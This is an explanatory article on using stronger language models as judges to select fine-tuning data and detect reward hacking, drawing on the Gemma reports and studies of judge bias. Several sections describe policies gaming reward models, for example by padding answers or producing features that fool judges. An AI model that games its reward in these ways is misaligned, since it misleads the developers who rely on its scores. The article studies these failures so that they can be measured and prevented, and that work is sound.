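# Using stronger language models as judges to select fine-tuning data and to check reward hacking in RLHF

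## The two uses of a stronger judge in fine-tuning

Developers build a chat assistant in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they train a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The pretrained model continues documents well but is a poor assistant, because it may follow a question with more questions like it instead of an answer. The second stage, fine-tuning, is much shorter and trains the model to follow instructions. It usually consists of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

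Both steps leave the developer to decide which example data to include and in what proportions, how long to train, and which settings to use. To make these decisions, the developer has to know whether one version of the model gives better responses than another. Human raters can judge this, but they are slow and expensive, and there may be dozens of versions to compare.

A cheaper option is to use a second language model, usually a larger one, as the judge. For each prompt in a set, the developer collects one response from the version under test and one from a fixed baseline model, and the judge picks the better one. The test version's win rate is the share of prompts on which it beats the baseline, with a tie counted as half a win. Google DeepMind's Gemma Team used such comparisons to choose the SFT data for Google's first Gemma models, a pair of small language models that anyone can download.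 According to the technical report, *Gemma* (2024), the team also used them in RLHF to tune the settings and to guard against reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without giving better answers.

### Supervised fine-tuning and the data mixture

In SFT the developer collects prompts with good responses and trains the model to reproduce the responses. For a prompt $x$ and a response made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, training lowers the quantity

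$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to each token after the ones before it. The quantity, called the loss, is small when the model finds the example response likely.

The examples, some written by people and some by other models, come from many sources. The data mixture is the set of sources and the share of examples drawn from each. A developer might draw 40% of the examples from general conversation, 30% from mathematics, 20% from programming and 10% from polite refusals of harmful requests. If the developer moves ten percentage points from conversation to refusals, the model may become safer, but it may also start refusing harmless questions.

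The developer cannot use the loss to decide whether that was a good trade, because the loss measures how closely the model imitates the examples it is given, and every mixture has different examples. A mixture full of short, predictable answers will produce a low loss even if nobody wants such answers. The developer has to look at what the finished model writes, and can use a judge to evaluate it.

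### RLHF, the reward model and the policy

SFT needs somebody to write a good response to every prompt. RLHF asks for less. People look at two responses to the same prompt and say which they prefer, and the developer fits a reward model to these preference pairs. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$. The usual link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry model, after a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on ranking by paired comparisons:

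$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that a rater prefers the first response, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The predicted chance of this preference is 50% if the two scores are equal, 73% if the first response scores 1 higher, and 88% if it scores 2 higher. To fit the model, the developer minimizes $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all the pairs, where $y_w$ is the response the rater preferred and $y_l$ is the other one. Only gaps between scores enter the formula, so a reward of 7 has no meaning by itself. The model also learns to use any feature that predicts the raters' choices, including features the raters never cared about.

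Next comes the reinforcement learning proper. The developer takes the SFT model and goes on training it, now to score highly on the reward model. The model under training is the policy. It generates a response, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes well-scored responses more likely and badly scored ones less so. The standard objective has a second term:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big( r(x,y) \big) \; - \; \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

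$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left( \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right)$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures in nats (units of the natural logarithm) how far the policy has moved from its starting point $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the SFT model. The divergence is zero if the policy is identical to the SFT model, and $\ln 100$, or about 4.6 nats, if the policy always gives a response that the SFT model gave one time in a hundred. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Developers include the penalty because the reward model has learned mostly from ordinary responses, and its scores become less trustworthy as the policy's responses become stranger.

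The Gemma Team followed this recipe closely. They collected preferences from human raters and used them to train a reward function under the Bradley-Terry model. They then optimized the policy with a variant of REINFORCE, an old and simple reinforcement learning algorithm, and added a KL term to keep the policy close to the SFT model.

### Reward hacking

The reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy can exploit the difference. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) listed reward hacking among the practical problems of AI safety and described it as a clever solution that satisfies the designer's formal objective but perverts its intent. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse et al., 2022) gave a mathematical definition, under which a proxy for the true reward is hackable if some change of policy raises the expected proxy reward and lowers the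 expected true reward. The paper also proved that hackability is very hard to rule out, because when all stochastic policies are allowed, two reward functions that rank policies differently can avoid it only if one of them is constant, and so useless for training.

For example, suppose raters tend to pick longer answers because, in the pairs they saw, the longer answer often had more useful detail. The reward model may then learn to give points for length itself. If padding an answer with empty sentences adds 0.5 to its score, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the padded version a 62% chance of being preferred to the original, which is a mild tendency.

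The training objective can turn the mild tendency into a rule. The policy that maximizes it has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If the SFT model was equally likely to give the padded answer and the plain one, the optimal policy favors the padded one by odds of $e^{0.5/\beta}$ to 1. With $\beta = 0.5$ that is about 2.7 to 1. With $\beta = 0.1$ it is about 148 to 1, and the policy pads nearly every time. A larger $\beta$ reduces padding, but it reduces real improvements at the same rate, because the penalty applies equally to both. The developer needs some other evidence about quality to choose $\beta$ and decide when to stop, since the reward goes up whether the answers are improving or just being padded.

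### What the Gemma Team did with a judge

To compare SFT mixtures, the team generated responses from a test model and a baseline model to prompts kept out of training. They shuffled each pair at random, because judges can favour a response for its position, and asked a larger, highly capable model which response it preferred. They used separate prompt sets for abilities such as instruction following, factuality, creativity and safety, so they could see when a mixture improved one ability but worsened another. They used more than one judge. To bring the verdicts closer to human preferences, they had the judges reason step by step before answering and gave them rubrics and "constitutions" (written lists of principles). They chose the final mixture and settings to increase helpfulness while reducing harms from unsafe or invented content.

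The team devoted one sentence to RLHF. They used a high-capacity model as an automatic rater, again in side-by-side comparisons against baseline models, to tune hyperparameters (settings such as $\beta$ or the learning rate) and "additionally mitigate reward hacking". They did not explain how it mitigated reward hacking. Presumably they trained several policies, compared them by win rate as well as reward, and distrusted any run in which the reward rose but the win rate did not, since that would be the natural procedure.

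The team left out many other details that a reader would need to copy the method. They did not name the judges, so nobody outside Google can test them. They also did not say how many mixtures they compared. The more they compared, the more likely it is that the best one came first partly by luck.

*Gemma* does not identify the baselines either. It does name one outside model, Mistral 7B v0.2 Instruct, but as the opponent in a separate test of the final release candidates, with people as raters. The 7-billion-parameter Gemma model won 42.5% of comparisons on about 1,000 instruction-following prompts, tied 18.4% and lost 39.1%. Its win rate of 51.7% counts each tie as half a win.

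The same test was a good opportunity to measure how often the judges agreed with people on the prompts that people had rated, but the team published no such figure. They also published no measurement of the hacking they prevented, such as a comparison between a policy tuned with the judge's help and one tuned without it. The account is therefore good evidence that a major developer worked this way in 2024, but it doesn't show how much the judge contributed, since the final models' results also reflect everything else in the recipe.

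### The later Gemma reports

The team has published three further main reports on the family, and none of their sections on fine-tuning describes either use of a judge.

*Gemma 2* (2024) again states that the developers chose mixtures and settings to improve helpfulness and reduce harms, but not how they measured this. A stronger model now has a different role in SFT, as a "teacher" that writes most of the example responses the smaller model learns to imitate. For RLHF, the team kept a similar algorithm but changed the reward model, which is now "an order of magnitude larger than the policy". For the 9-billion-parameter model, that would mean a reward model of roughly 90 billion parameters, though the team gave no exact size. They also focused the new reward model more on multi-turn conversations.

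The large model in *Gemma 2* has a different function from the judge in the first report, although both grade a smaller model. It produces the training signal itself, and the policy learns to get high scores from it. Its size may well make it harder to exploit, but someone would still need a separate check for whether the policy had managed to do so. *Gemma 2* also mentions the LLM Comparator, a tool for analysing side-by-side evaluations, but as part of a toolkit for developers who build on the models.

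*Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes several sources of reward. For some tasks, the team used reward models trained on human feedback and averaged the weights of several such models into one. Alexandre Ramé and colleagues had proposed this technique in 2024 as a remedy for reward hacking. For programming, the team used feedback from running the code, and for mathematics they compared the policy's answer with the known correct one. They wrote that they "carefully optimize" the fine-tuning data to maximize performance, but did not say how they compared one mixture with another. They filtered out duplicates and examples that contained certain personal information, unsafe or toxic outputs, or a model misidentifying itself. They also found that examples encouraging hedging, refusals and attribution to the context improve factuality. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) keeps the passage on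 data, describes the fine-tuning as similar to Gemma 3's, and adds a mode in which the model writes out its reasoning before it responds.

Google may have kept using judges, since technical reports leave out a great deal and "carefully optimize" could include side-by-side comparisons. But the only published evidence for the practice in the Gemma family is the two short passages from 2024.

As developers move towards rewards that a program can verify, they need a judge for fewer tasks. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) states that every prompt in the reinforcement learning data for Mellum 2, a model from the software company JetBrains, has an unambiguous correctness check, so its developers never had to train a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal". A test suite can check whether a function returns the right values, but no comparable check exists for whether a letter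 of condolence is tactful or an explanation is clear. For such prompts, developers still depend on the preferences of people or of models.

### A judge as a check and a judge as the reward

The 2024 Gemma recipe used two evaluators during RLHF. The reward model scored responses, and those scores shaped the policy's training. The judge compared policies, and its verdicts affected the final model only through the developers' choice of which runs and settings to keep. A held-out judge is one whose verdicts never serve as the reward in the run it evaluates.

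This limit on the judge's influence can be roughly estimated in bits. If a developer trains 16 policies and keeps the one with the highest win rate, the judge contributes at most $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits of information, however many prompts the comparison uses. As a reward, the same judge would influence every training step. One experiment in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) used a language model's verdicts as the reward on 40,000 training prompts. Even one yes-or-no verdict per prompt could provide up to 40,000 bits. If the judge favours padded answers, a developer who uses it only for selection may pick a somewhat padded policy, but none of the 16 was trained to score well with the judge. Using the judge as the reward trains the policy to produce whatever the judge scores highly, so the policy will learn to pad its answers if padding raises the reward.

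The same work shows how badly the second case can go. A policy of 4 billion parameters was trained against a judge of equal size that had been trained to judge and reasoned before each verdict. The policy's score on "Gold Elo", the study's stand-in for true quality, peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, the policy at its peak would beat the later one about 85% of the time. An untrained judge of the same size had produced a better policy by that step, at 542. Among judges that gave a verdict without reasoning first, however, the trained one kept its advantage throughout.

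Both arrangements have been used with Gemma models. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on a small Gemma 4 model, using 156 moral dilemmas from literature. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 serves only as a reference judge outside training, to test whether larger models judge better. *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a set of translation models built from Gemma 3. Their developers fine-tuned the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on human ratings of translation errors and used the resulting evaluator as one of several rewards in training. Its signal identified the particular stretch of text at fault, which gives the policy far more to learn from than a win rate would. Because the policy was trained to obtain high scores from this evaluator, a high score is weak evidence that the translations are good.

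A judge that does well in one role may not do well in the other. *Scaling Laws* used judges from different points in their training as rewards and found that the judge with the highest accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons did not necessarily produce the best policy. Accuracy on a fixed set measures how well a judge handles existing responses, but a policy in training keeps producing new ones, and produces more of whichever kind the judge overrates.

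## How a side-by-side comparison is run

A comparison starts with a set of prompts that the developer has kept out of training, since a candidate trained on them would do better on them than on real users' questions. The developer may keep a separate set for each ability, as the Gemma Team did. A set for instruction following might ask for a summary in exactly three sentences, one for factuality might mix questions that have known answers with questions that rest on a false premise, and one for creativity might ask for poems and stories. A safety set needs both harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them, because otherwise a model could do well by refusing everything.

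Prompt sets should be scored separately because a pooled win rate can hide differences between them. In the human evaluation of Gemma 1.1, the 2-billion-parameter model had a win rate against Mistral 7B of 45% on about 1,000 instruction-following prompts and 60.1% on about 400 safety prompts. Pooling the prompts would have given a win rate of about 49%, making the two models look evenly matched.

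Next the developer has both the candidate and the baseline respond to every prompt. The baseline's responses can be stored and reused for every later candidate. Both models need the same length limit and surrounding instructions, or the win rate will partly reflect differences in those settings. Chance also affects the result, because a language model normally picks each token at random according to its predicted probabilities and may answer a prompt well once and badly the next time. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, a study of how finely judges can tell models apart, Anand (2026) sampled twelve systems again under identical settings. Any difference a judge finds between two such samples from the same system is a false alarm, so a developer can test a whole evaluation by resampling a model in this way.

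A program then puts the two responses into the judge's prompt, labels them by position and records which one came from the candidate.

### The judge's instructions

Suppose the prompt is "Explain in two sentences, for a ten-year-old, why the sky is blue", and the program has put the candidate's response second. An invented set of instructions for the judge might run:

> Compare the two responses to the request below. First work out for yourself what a good answer must contain. Then check whether each response (1) is factually accurate, (2) follows every instruction and (3) is clear to the intended reader. Never prefer a false or dangerous response because it is better written. Ignore the order and length of the responses. End with "Verdict: 1", "Verdict: 2" or "Verdict: tie".

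The judge might reply:

> A good answer must say that air scatters blue light more than red. Response 1 says so but takes four sentences. Response 2 says so in two, in words a child would know. Verdict: 2

The request to work out an answer first is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before its conclusion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which *Gemma* cites for its comparisons, tested this on ten mathematics questions, judging each pair of answers in both orders. With the default instructions, which asked only for a short explanation before the verdict, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 judgments. Telling it to solve the problem first reduced this to 6. GPT-4 could often solve these problems on its own, but when it could see the two answers, it sometimes copied their mistakes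 into its own working. The researchers therefore had GPT-4 solve each problem separately and gave it that solution as a reference, which reduced the failures to 3. Twenty judgments is a very small sample, but the explanation is plausible and the remedy takes little extra computation.

The numbered criteria are a rubric. Without one, the judge may weigh accuracy against style differently from prompt to prompt. A developer can write a different rubric for each prompt set, so that an invented fact counts heavily against a response in the factuality set and a polite refusal counts in the candidate's favor when the request is harmful.

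The sentence about false or dangerous responses is the kind of principle that belongs in a constitution. It helps the judge when the criteria in the rubric conflict or don't cover the response. The Gemma Team cited Anthropic's 2022 work on Constitutional AI for the idea, but did not publish their own principles.

Instructions have a limited effect on a judge, including the instruction to ignore the order of the answers. Zheng and colleagues' default prompt told the judge to avoid position bias. They also tried a shorter prompt that left out both this warning and the request for an explanation. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65% of pairs with the full prompt and 62.5% with the short one, so the warning can't have done much.

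### From verdicts to a win rate

A program then extracts the verdict from the judge's text. In the example, it finds "2", looks up which model wrote the second response, and records a win for the candidate. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) includes sample code for these steps. The line that maps the position back to a model is easy to forget. If the code shuffles the responses but omits that line, the candidate's win rate will be near 50% however good the candidate is.

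Some replies contain no usable verdict. When Zheng and colleagues tested Vicuna-13B, a small open model from 2023, with their default prompt, it broke the required format in 22.5% of its judgments. Stronger judges rarely do this, and a developer can force the output into a fixed form, as *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) did. More recently, however, Anand found that judges that reason at length returned empty replies when the output limit left room only for a score. If the program drops unusable replies without reporting them, the win rate covers fewer prompts than the developer thinks, and probably not a random selection of them.

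Judges may also give graded verdicts. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, used a five-step scale from a clear loss to a clear win and collapsed it to 0 for a loss, 0.5 for a tie and 1 for a win. The average of these values is the win rate. With $W$ wins, $T$ ties and $L$ losses,

$$\text{win rate} = \frac{W + \tfrac{1}{2}T}{W + T + L}$$

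For example, human judges compared the larger Gemma 1.1 model with Mistral 7B. On the instruction-following prompts, Gemma won 52.2% of comparisons, tied 18.1% and lost 29.8%. Counting each tie as half a win adds 9.05 points, which gives the published win rate of 61.2% (the first release's was 51.7%). Leaving out the ties would give 52.2 / 82.0, or 63.7%, from the same ratings.

Other papers report the same quantity on different scales. Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, compared models fine-tuned on a tenth of a dataset with a model fine-tuned on all of it. Their "winning score" is wins minus losses, divided by the number of prompts, plus 1. This is twice the win rate, if a tie counts as half a win. One model's score of 1.215, which they describe as an improvement of 21.5%, is therefore a win rate of about 60.8%.

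Some developers forbid ties, but this discards information. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that the share of ties cannot be recovered from forced choices alone. If the judge picks the candidate on 60% of prompts, the candidate may be better on 60% and worse on 40%, or it may be better on 35%, worse on 15% and equal on 50%, with the judge splitting the equal pairs evenly. The judge may also split them unevenly, and a judge that has to choose between equal responses is likely to rely on something irrelevant.

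### How precise the Gemma figure is

Each prompt contributes a score of 1, 0.5 or 0. With the shares above, the variance of one score is

$$0.522 \times 1^2 + 0.181 \times 0.5^2 - 0.6125^2 \approx 0.192$$

and its standard deviation is about 0.438. For 1,000 independent ratings, the 95% interval would extend $1.96 \times 0.438 / \sqrt{1000}$, or about 2.7 percentage points, on either side of the win rate, from roughly 58.5% to 64%. The published interval is narrower, from 59.3% to 63%. It would take more than 2,000 independent ratings to produce one that narrow. The main text of *Gemma* gives neither the method behind the interval nor the number of ratings per prompt, so a reader cannot account for the difference.

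In general, a developer can't treat several ratings of one prompt as independent. All the raters see the same two responses. If the candidate's response contains an obvious mistake, most of them will vote against it, and a fifth vote says little that the first four did not. When each of $n$ prompts gets $m$ ratings, and two ratings of the same prompt have a correlation of $\rho$, the ratings are worth only

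$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Three ratings on each of 1,000 prompts, with a correlation of 0.5, are worth 1,500 and not 3,000. Even an unlimited number of ratings would be worth no more than $n/\rho$, or 2,000, because the raters can never say how the models would do on prompts outside the set.

The same applies when a developer asks a language model for its verdict several times. Repetition averages out the randomness in the judge's output but doesn't correct for the choice of prompts. Even the averaging works only if each reply is newly generated. Anand found at first that 99.8% of the repeated ratings were exact copies, because the service that relayed the calls had stored the earlier replies and returned them again. Anyone who missed this would have mistaken the copies for consistent judging.

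### Position bias

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favor a response because of its place in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues measured it with MT-Bench, their set of 80 two-part questions. They had GPT-3.5 answer the first part of each question twice, then showed each pair of answers to a judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts across the two orders on 65% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Anthropic's Claude-v1 on 23.8%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favored whichever answer came first.

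This test was deliberately hard because both answers came from the same model. When GPT-4 compared GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B, it was consistent on 98.8% of prompts. GPT-4 was also more consistent on mathematics questions (86%) than on writing questions (42%). Both patterns are a problem for a developer choosing between fine-tuned versions of one pretrained model, because the versions' responses will often be close and a judge is most needed on open-ended prompts.

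All of these judges are now obsolete, but newer ones have the same fault to varying degrees. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that, in a test on 1,120 pairs of answers, reversing the order produced inconsistent verdicts on 76.2% of pairs for Llama3-8B-Instruct, 44.4% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 25.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. Anand measured how order affects the win rate. When four judges compared twelve systems with a fixed baseline on 24 prompts, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often if its response came first. That is larger than the typical improvement claimed in 53 published win-rate comparisons, which was 7.0 points. Anand also audited papers that compare systems with a judge and found that only about 16% controlled for order.

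A fixed order is a problem even for a developer who only wants to rank candidates, because it doesn't shift all of them equally. In Anand's data, the advantage of being placed first varied widely between systems and reached 25 points for one of them. The sample was small, so the extreme figure is uncertain, but a fixed order could clearly reverse a ranking. More prompts would not help, because the order biases every comparison in the same direction. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) lists this as a limitation of its own main experiment, which always put the reference answer first.

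To offset bias from the order of the responses, the developer usually either chooses the order at random for each prompt, as the Gemma Team did, or has the judge compare every pair in both orders.

Random order stops the bias from favoring either model, but it still distorts the win rate. Suppose the judge simply follows position on a share $b$ of the prompts and judges correctly on the rest, where the candidate's true win rate is $w$. On the prompts where position decides, the candidate comes first half the time and so wins half the time. The measured win rate is therefore

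$$\frac{b}{2} + (1-b)\,w$$

With $w = 60\%$ and $b = 0.3$, the measured win rate under random order is 15% + 42% = 57%. If the judge's bias always favors the first position, a fixed order would give 72% with the candidate first and 42% with the candidate second. Under random order, the bias never moves a win rate across 50%, but it pulls every win rate towards 50%, so real differences look smaller and are harder to detect.

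When the judge sees both orders, Zheng and colleagues count a win only if it prefers the same response each time, and otherwise record a tie. Under the same assumptions, the expected result is again 57%, because each prompt on which position decides now counts as half a win. With 1,000 prompts, the 95% interval shrinks from about ±3.1 points to ±2.6, but this takes twice as many calls to the judge. If suitable prompts are plentiful, it is better to use those calls on 2,000 prompts in random order, which gives an interval of about ±2.2 points.

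Judging both orders also shows the developer how often the verdict flips, which gives an estimate of $b$. The developer can then solve the formula for $w$ and turn the 57% back into 60%. This correction is right only if the candidate would also have won 60% of the prompts on which position decided the verdict. If the responses to those prompts were equally good, they should count as ties, and 57% is the correct figure.

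*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) provides some evidence that recording a tie loses almost no information when a judge's verdict flips with the order of the responses. Four judges compared pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark that supplies a reference verdict for each pair. When the verdict stayed the same after the order changed, it matched the reference 60–69% of the time. When it flipped, the verdict from the original order matched 47–51% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. The judges had still missed differences that the reference recorded, so a tie of this kind doesn't prove that two responses are equally good.

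Position may also influence a verdict without deciding it. Zhang and colleagues model this by adding a fixed amount to the log-odds of choosing whichever response comes first. The amount is negative if the judge favors the second response. If a judge picks the candidate's response 80% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, the log-odds are 1.39 and 0. Averaging them cancels the effect of position and gives 0.69, which corresponds to a 67% preference for the candidate's response. Both orders are needed to separate the effect of the response from the effect of its position.

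### Pairwise verdicts and single scores

A judge can also score each response on its own, say from 1 to 10, and the developer can compare the averages. The judge sees only one response at a time, so it can't favor the one shown first. Scoring also requires fewer calls to the judge when many models are compared with one another. Don-Yehiya and colleagues needed 173,250 comparisons per judge to compare every pair of 22 models on 750 prompts. Scoring each response once would have taken 16,500 calls. But most of this reduction disappears when each candidate is compared only with one fixed baseline, as in the Gemma procedure.

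Single scores are coarse, so two responses may both get an 8 even though a judge who saw them together would easily pick one. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4's pairwise verdicts on opening questions matched those of human experts 66% of the time when ties counted, compared with 60% for verdicts derived from its single scores. In cases without ties, both methods reached 85%.

Anand found a larger difference in how well judges agree about which systems are better. The measure is the share of variation in systems' results that would reflect real differences between systems if one judge had unlimited prompts. It was between 0.60 and 0.79 for single scores on four prompt sets, and 0.986 for pairwise verdicts in both orders. Part of the gap arose because the panel for the single scores included a deliberately weak judge and an outdated one. With six current judges, single scores reached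 0.80 to 0.93. The pairwise figure also comes from only 11 systems. Pairwise verdicts probably do have an advantage, but a smaller one than the original figures suggest, and agreement between judges doesn't show that they are right.

Order can also matter when a judge scores one response at a time. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that a judge's scores can depend on the order in which a rubric lists the possible scores or the criteria.

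The most serious objection to pairwise judging comes from *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether verdicts changed when responses were given features that a judge likes but that do not improve them. Pairwise preferences flipped in about 35% of cases, compared with only 9% for absolute scores. One possible reason is that an irrelevant difference stands out when two responses are otherwise similar. Absolute scores may have a weakness of their own. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) cites earlier work in which they were easier to fool than pairwise comparisons with responses written to attack the judge.

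The result matters more for RLHF than for choosing a data mixture, because a policy that has learned to exploit its reward model may produce the sort of feature that Tripathi and colleagues added by hand. A developer who relies on pairwise verdicts to catch reward hacking could also have the judge score a sample of the same responses individually, and read the ones on which the two methods disagree.

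## Choosing the baseline and the number of prompts

A win rate describes a candidate only relative to one baseline. Suppose mixture A scores 54% and mixture B scores 51% against the same baseline. The developer will probably conclude that A is better than B, although the judge has never compared the two. That conclusion assumes the judge's preferences are transitive, meaning that if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it also prefers X to Z.

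This rule can fail when the judge's preferences are circular. Suppose the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. With C as the baseline, B wins and A loses, so B ranks above A, even though the judge prefers A in a direct comparison. Whichever of the three is the baseline, the other two are ranked in the opposite order from a direct comparison.

A judge can have circular preferences even when it follows a sensible rule. Suppose it picks the more accurate response when the difference in accuracy is obvious, and the better-written one otherwise. Response A is the best written and least accurate, C is the worst written and most accurate, and B is in between on both. A beats B and B beats C on style, because each difference in accuracy is too small to notice. But C beats A, because the difference in accuracy between them is obvious.

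### How often preferences are circular

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 prompts that normally ranks models by their win rate against a version of GPT-4-Turbo. They gave each pair of responses to the judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, in both orders and averaged each judge's probabilities for each choice across the two orders. They treated an average within 2.5 points of 50% as a tie.

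GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive on 8.45% of prompts when it compared three models of similar strength, and on 3.98% when the models were far apart in strength. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was between 21% and 23% however far apart the models were. Most of these cases were milder contradictions, such as preferring A to B and B to C but calling A and C equal, rather than full circles, where the judge prefers C to A. When the researchers dropped the tie category, so that only full circles counted, GPT-4-Turbo's rates fell to 2.86% and 0.25%.

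Position bias explains much of the non-transitivity. When GPT-4-Turbo judged the three similar models, its preferences were non-transitive on 68 prompts, and on 67 of those, reversing the order of the answers changed at least one preference. But reducing position bias does not always reduce non-transitivity. When Xu and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo reason before answering, its preferences became more consistent across the two orders, yet the number of non-transitive prompts rose from 68 to 153.

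Averaging over many prompts hides most of these contradictions. Xu and colleagues compared all pairs of 20 models and found none that beat each other in a circle on overall win rate. The sizes of the win rates were still not fully consistent. GPT-4-Turbo scored 50% against GPT-4o, and GPT-4o scored 68% against Claude 3 Opus, so GPT-4-Turbo should also have scored 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it scored 72%. When the researchers used each model in turn as the baseline, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. Some of the changes in rank are probably due to chance, since a win rate from 805 prompts can easily be off by two points, and some of the models were closer together than that.

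Newer judges also contradict themselves, but studies count the contradictions differently, so their figures are hard to compare. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports circular preferences in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5 when they judged long answers to questions. In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that with Qwen2.5-Max as the judge, 67.96% of responses belong to a group containing a contradiction. A single changed verdict can put several responses into such a group.

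*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) had judges compare eight summaries of each document and found at least one circle (A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A) in 33% to 50% of documents. Circles can be rare and still appear in that many documents, because eight summaries make 56 groups of three. If 1% of groups were circular and the circles fell at random, about 43% of documents would contain at least one. But the circles clustered in certain documents. On the worst document, 30.4% of one judge's groups were circular, so a developer can use circles to find prompts on which the judge is unreliable.

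More prompts would remove the effect of circles if the circles were only random noise around one true ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found inconsistencies in language models' own choices, including choices between moral dilemmas, that no single ranking with random noise could explain. This result may not carry over to judging responses, which is a different task, but it is a reason not to rely on more prompts to fix the problem.

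A better remedy is to compare every candidate with every other and fit a Bradley-Terry score to each. In Xu and colleagues' test, this raised the rank correlation with human preferences from 95.0% to 96.4%, with both methods correcting for response length. The gain is small, and adding a twentieth model to a full tournament requires comparing it with 19 others. Xu and colleagues also propose matching each new model with opponents of similar strength, which would take about five comparisons.

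### Strong and weak baselines

Developers often choose a strong model as the baseline. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, for example, used Gemini-2.5-Pro in its run of Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that comparing models against a strong baseline can be a poor way to rank them.

The researchers ran 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0, of which 500 are difficult real requests and 250 are creative writing tasks. Five open-weight judges compared every pair of models on every prompt, for a total of 866,250 comparisons. For each judge, the researchers ranked the models using only the comparisons with one baseline, then checked this ranking against the ranking from all pairs. They repeated this with each of the 22 models as the baseline.

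Their measure of agreement was Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. These are four of the baselines, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge:

| Baseline | Agreement with all-pairs ranking ($\tau$) | Informative prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.957 | 57.8% |
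| o3-mini | 0.948 | 61.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.827 | 50.9% |
| o3 | 0.818 | 45.5% |

The best baseline put 5 of the 231 pairs in the wrong order. The worst was o3, the strongest model, which put 21 in the wrong order. Agreement plotted against the baseline's own rank formed an inverted U, with the highest agreement for mid-ranked baselines and the lowest for those at the top and bottom.

The evidence that very strong models make poor baselines is more consistent than the evidence that weak ones do. For all five judges, using o3 as the baseline produced the ranking that agreed least with both the all-pairs ranking and a human ranking from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between responses. Llama 4 Maverick, a weaker model, was a poor baseline with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge but did better than most with GPT-OSS 120B, perhaps because that judge ranked it higher. On AlpacaEval, with 11 older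 models, the clear failure was a weak model, Falcon 40B, at 0.600.

Agreement with people was much lower. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, it ranged from 0.324 with o3 as the baseline to 0.581 with Qwen3 32B, and the all-pairs ranking reached only 0.495. A good baseline therefore can't make up for a judge whose preferences differ from people's. But the choice of baseline mattered about as much as the choice of judge. Agreement with people differed by 0.18 between the best and worst judges, and by 0.18 to 0.31 between the best and worst baselines, depending on the judge. The scores for the best baselines are somewhat inflated, because the top result out of 22 is partly due to luck.

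### Informative prompts

Very strong or very weak models make poor baselines because so many of their comparisons have the same result. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so comparisons with o3 on those prompts cannot help rank the other 21 models.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative about two candidates if the candidates get different verdicts against the baseline. Averaged over all pairs of candidates, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the baseline and 61% with o3-mini, the highest share for any baseline.

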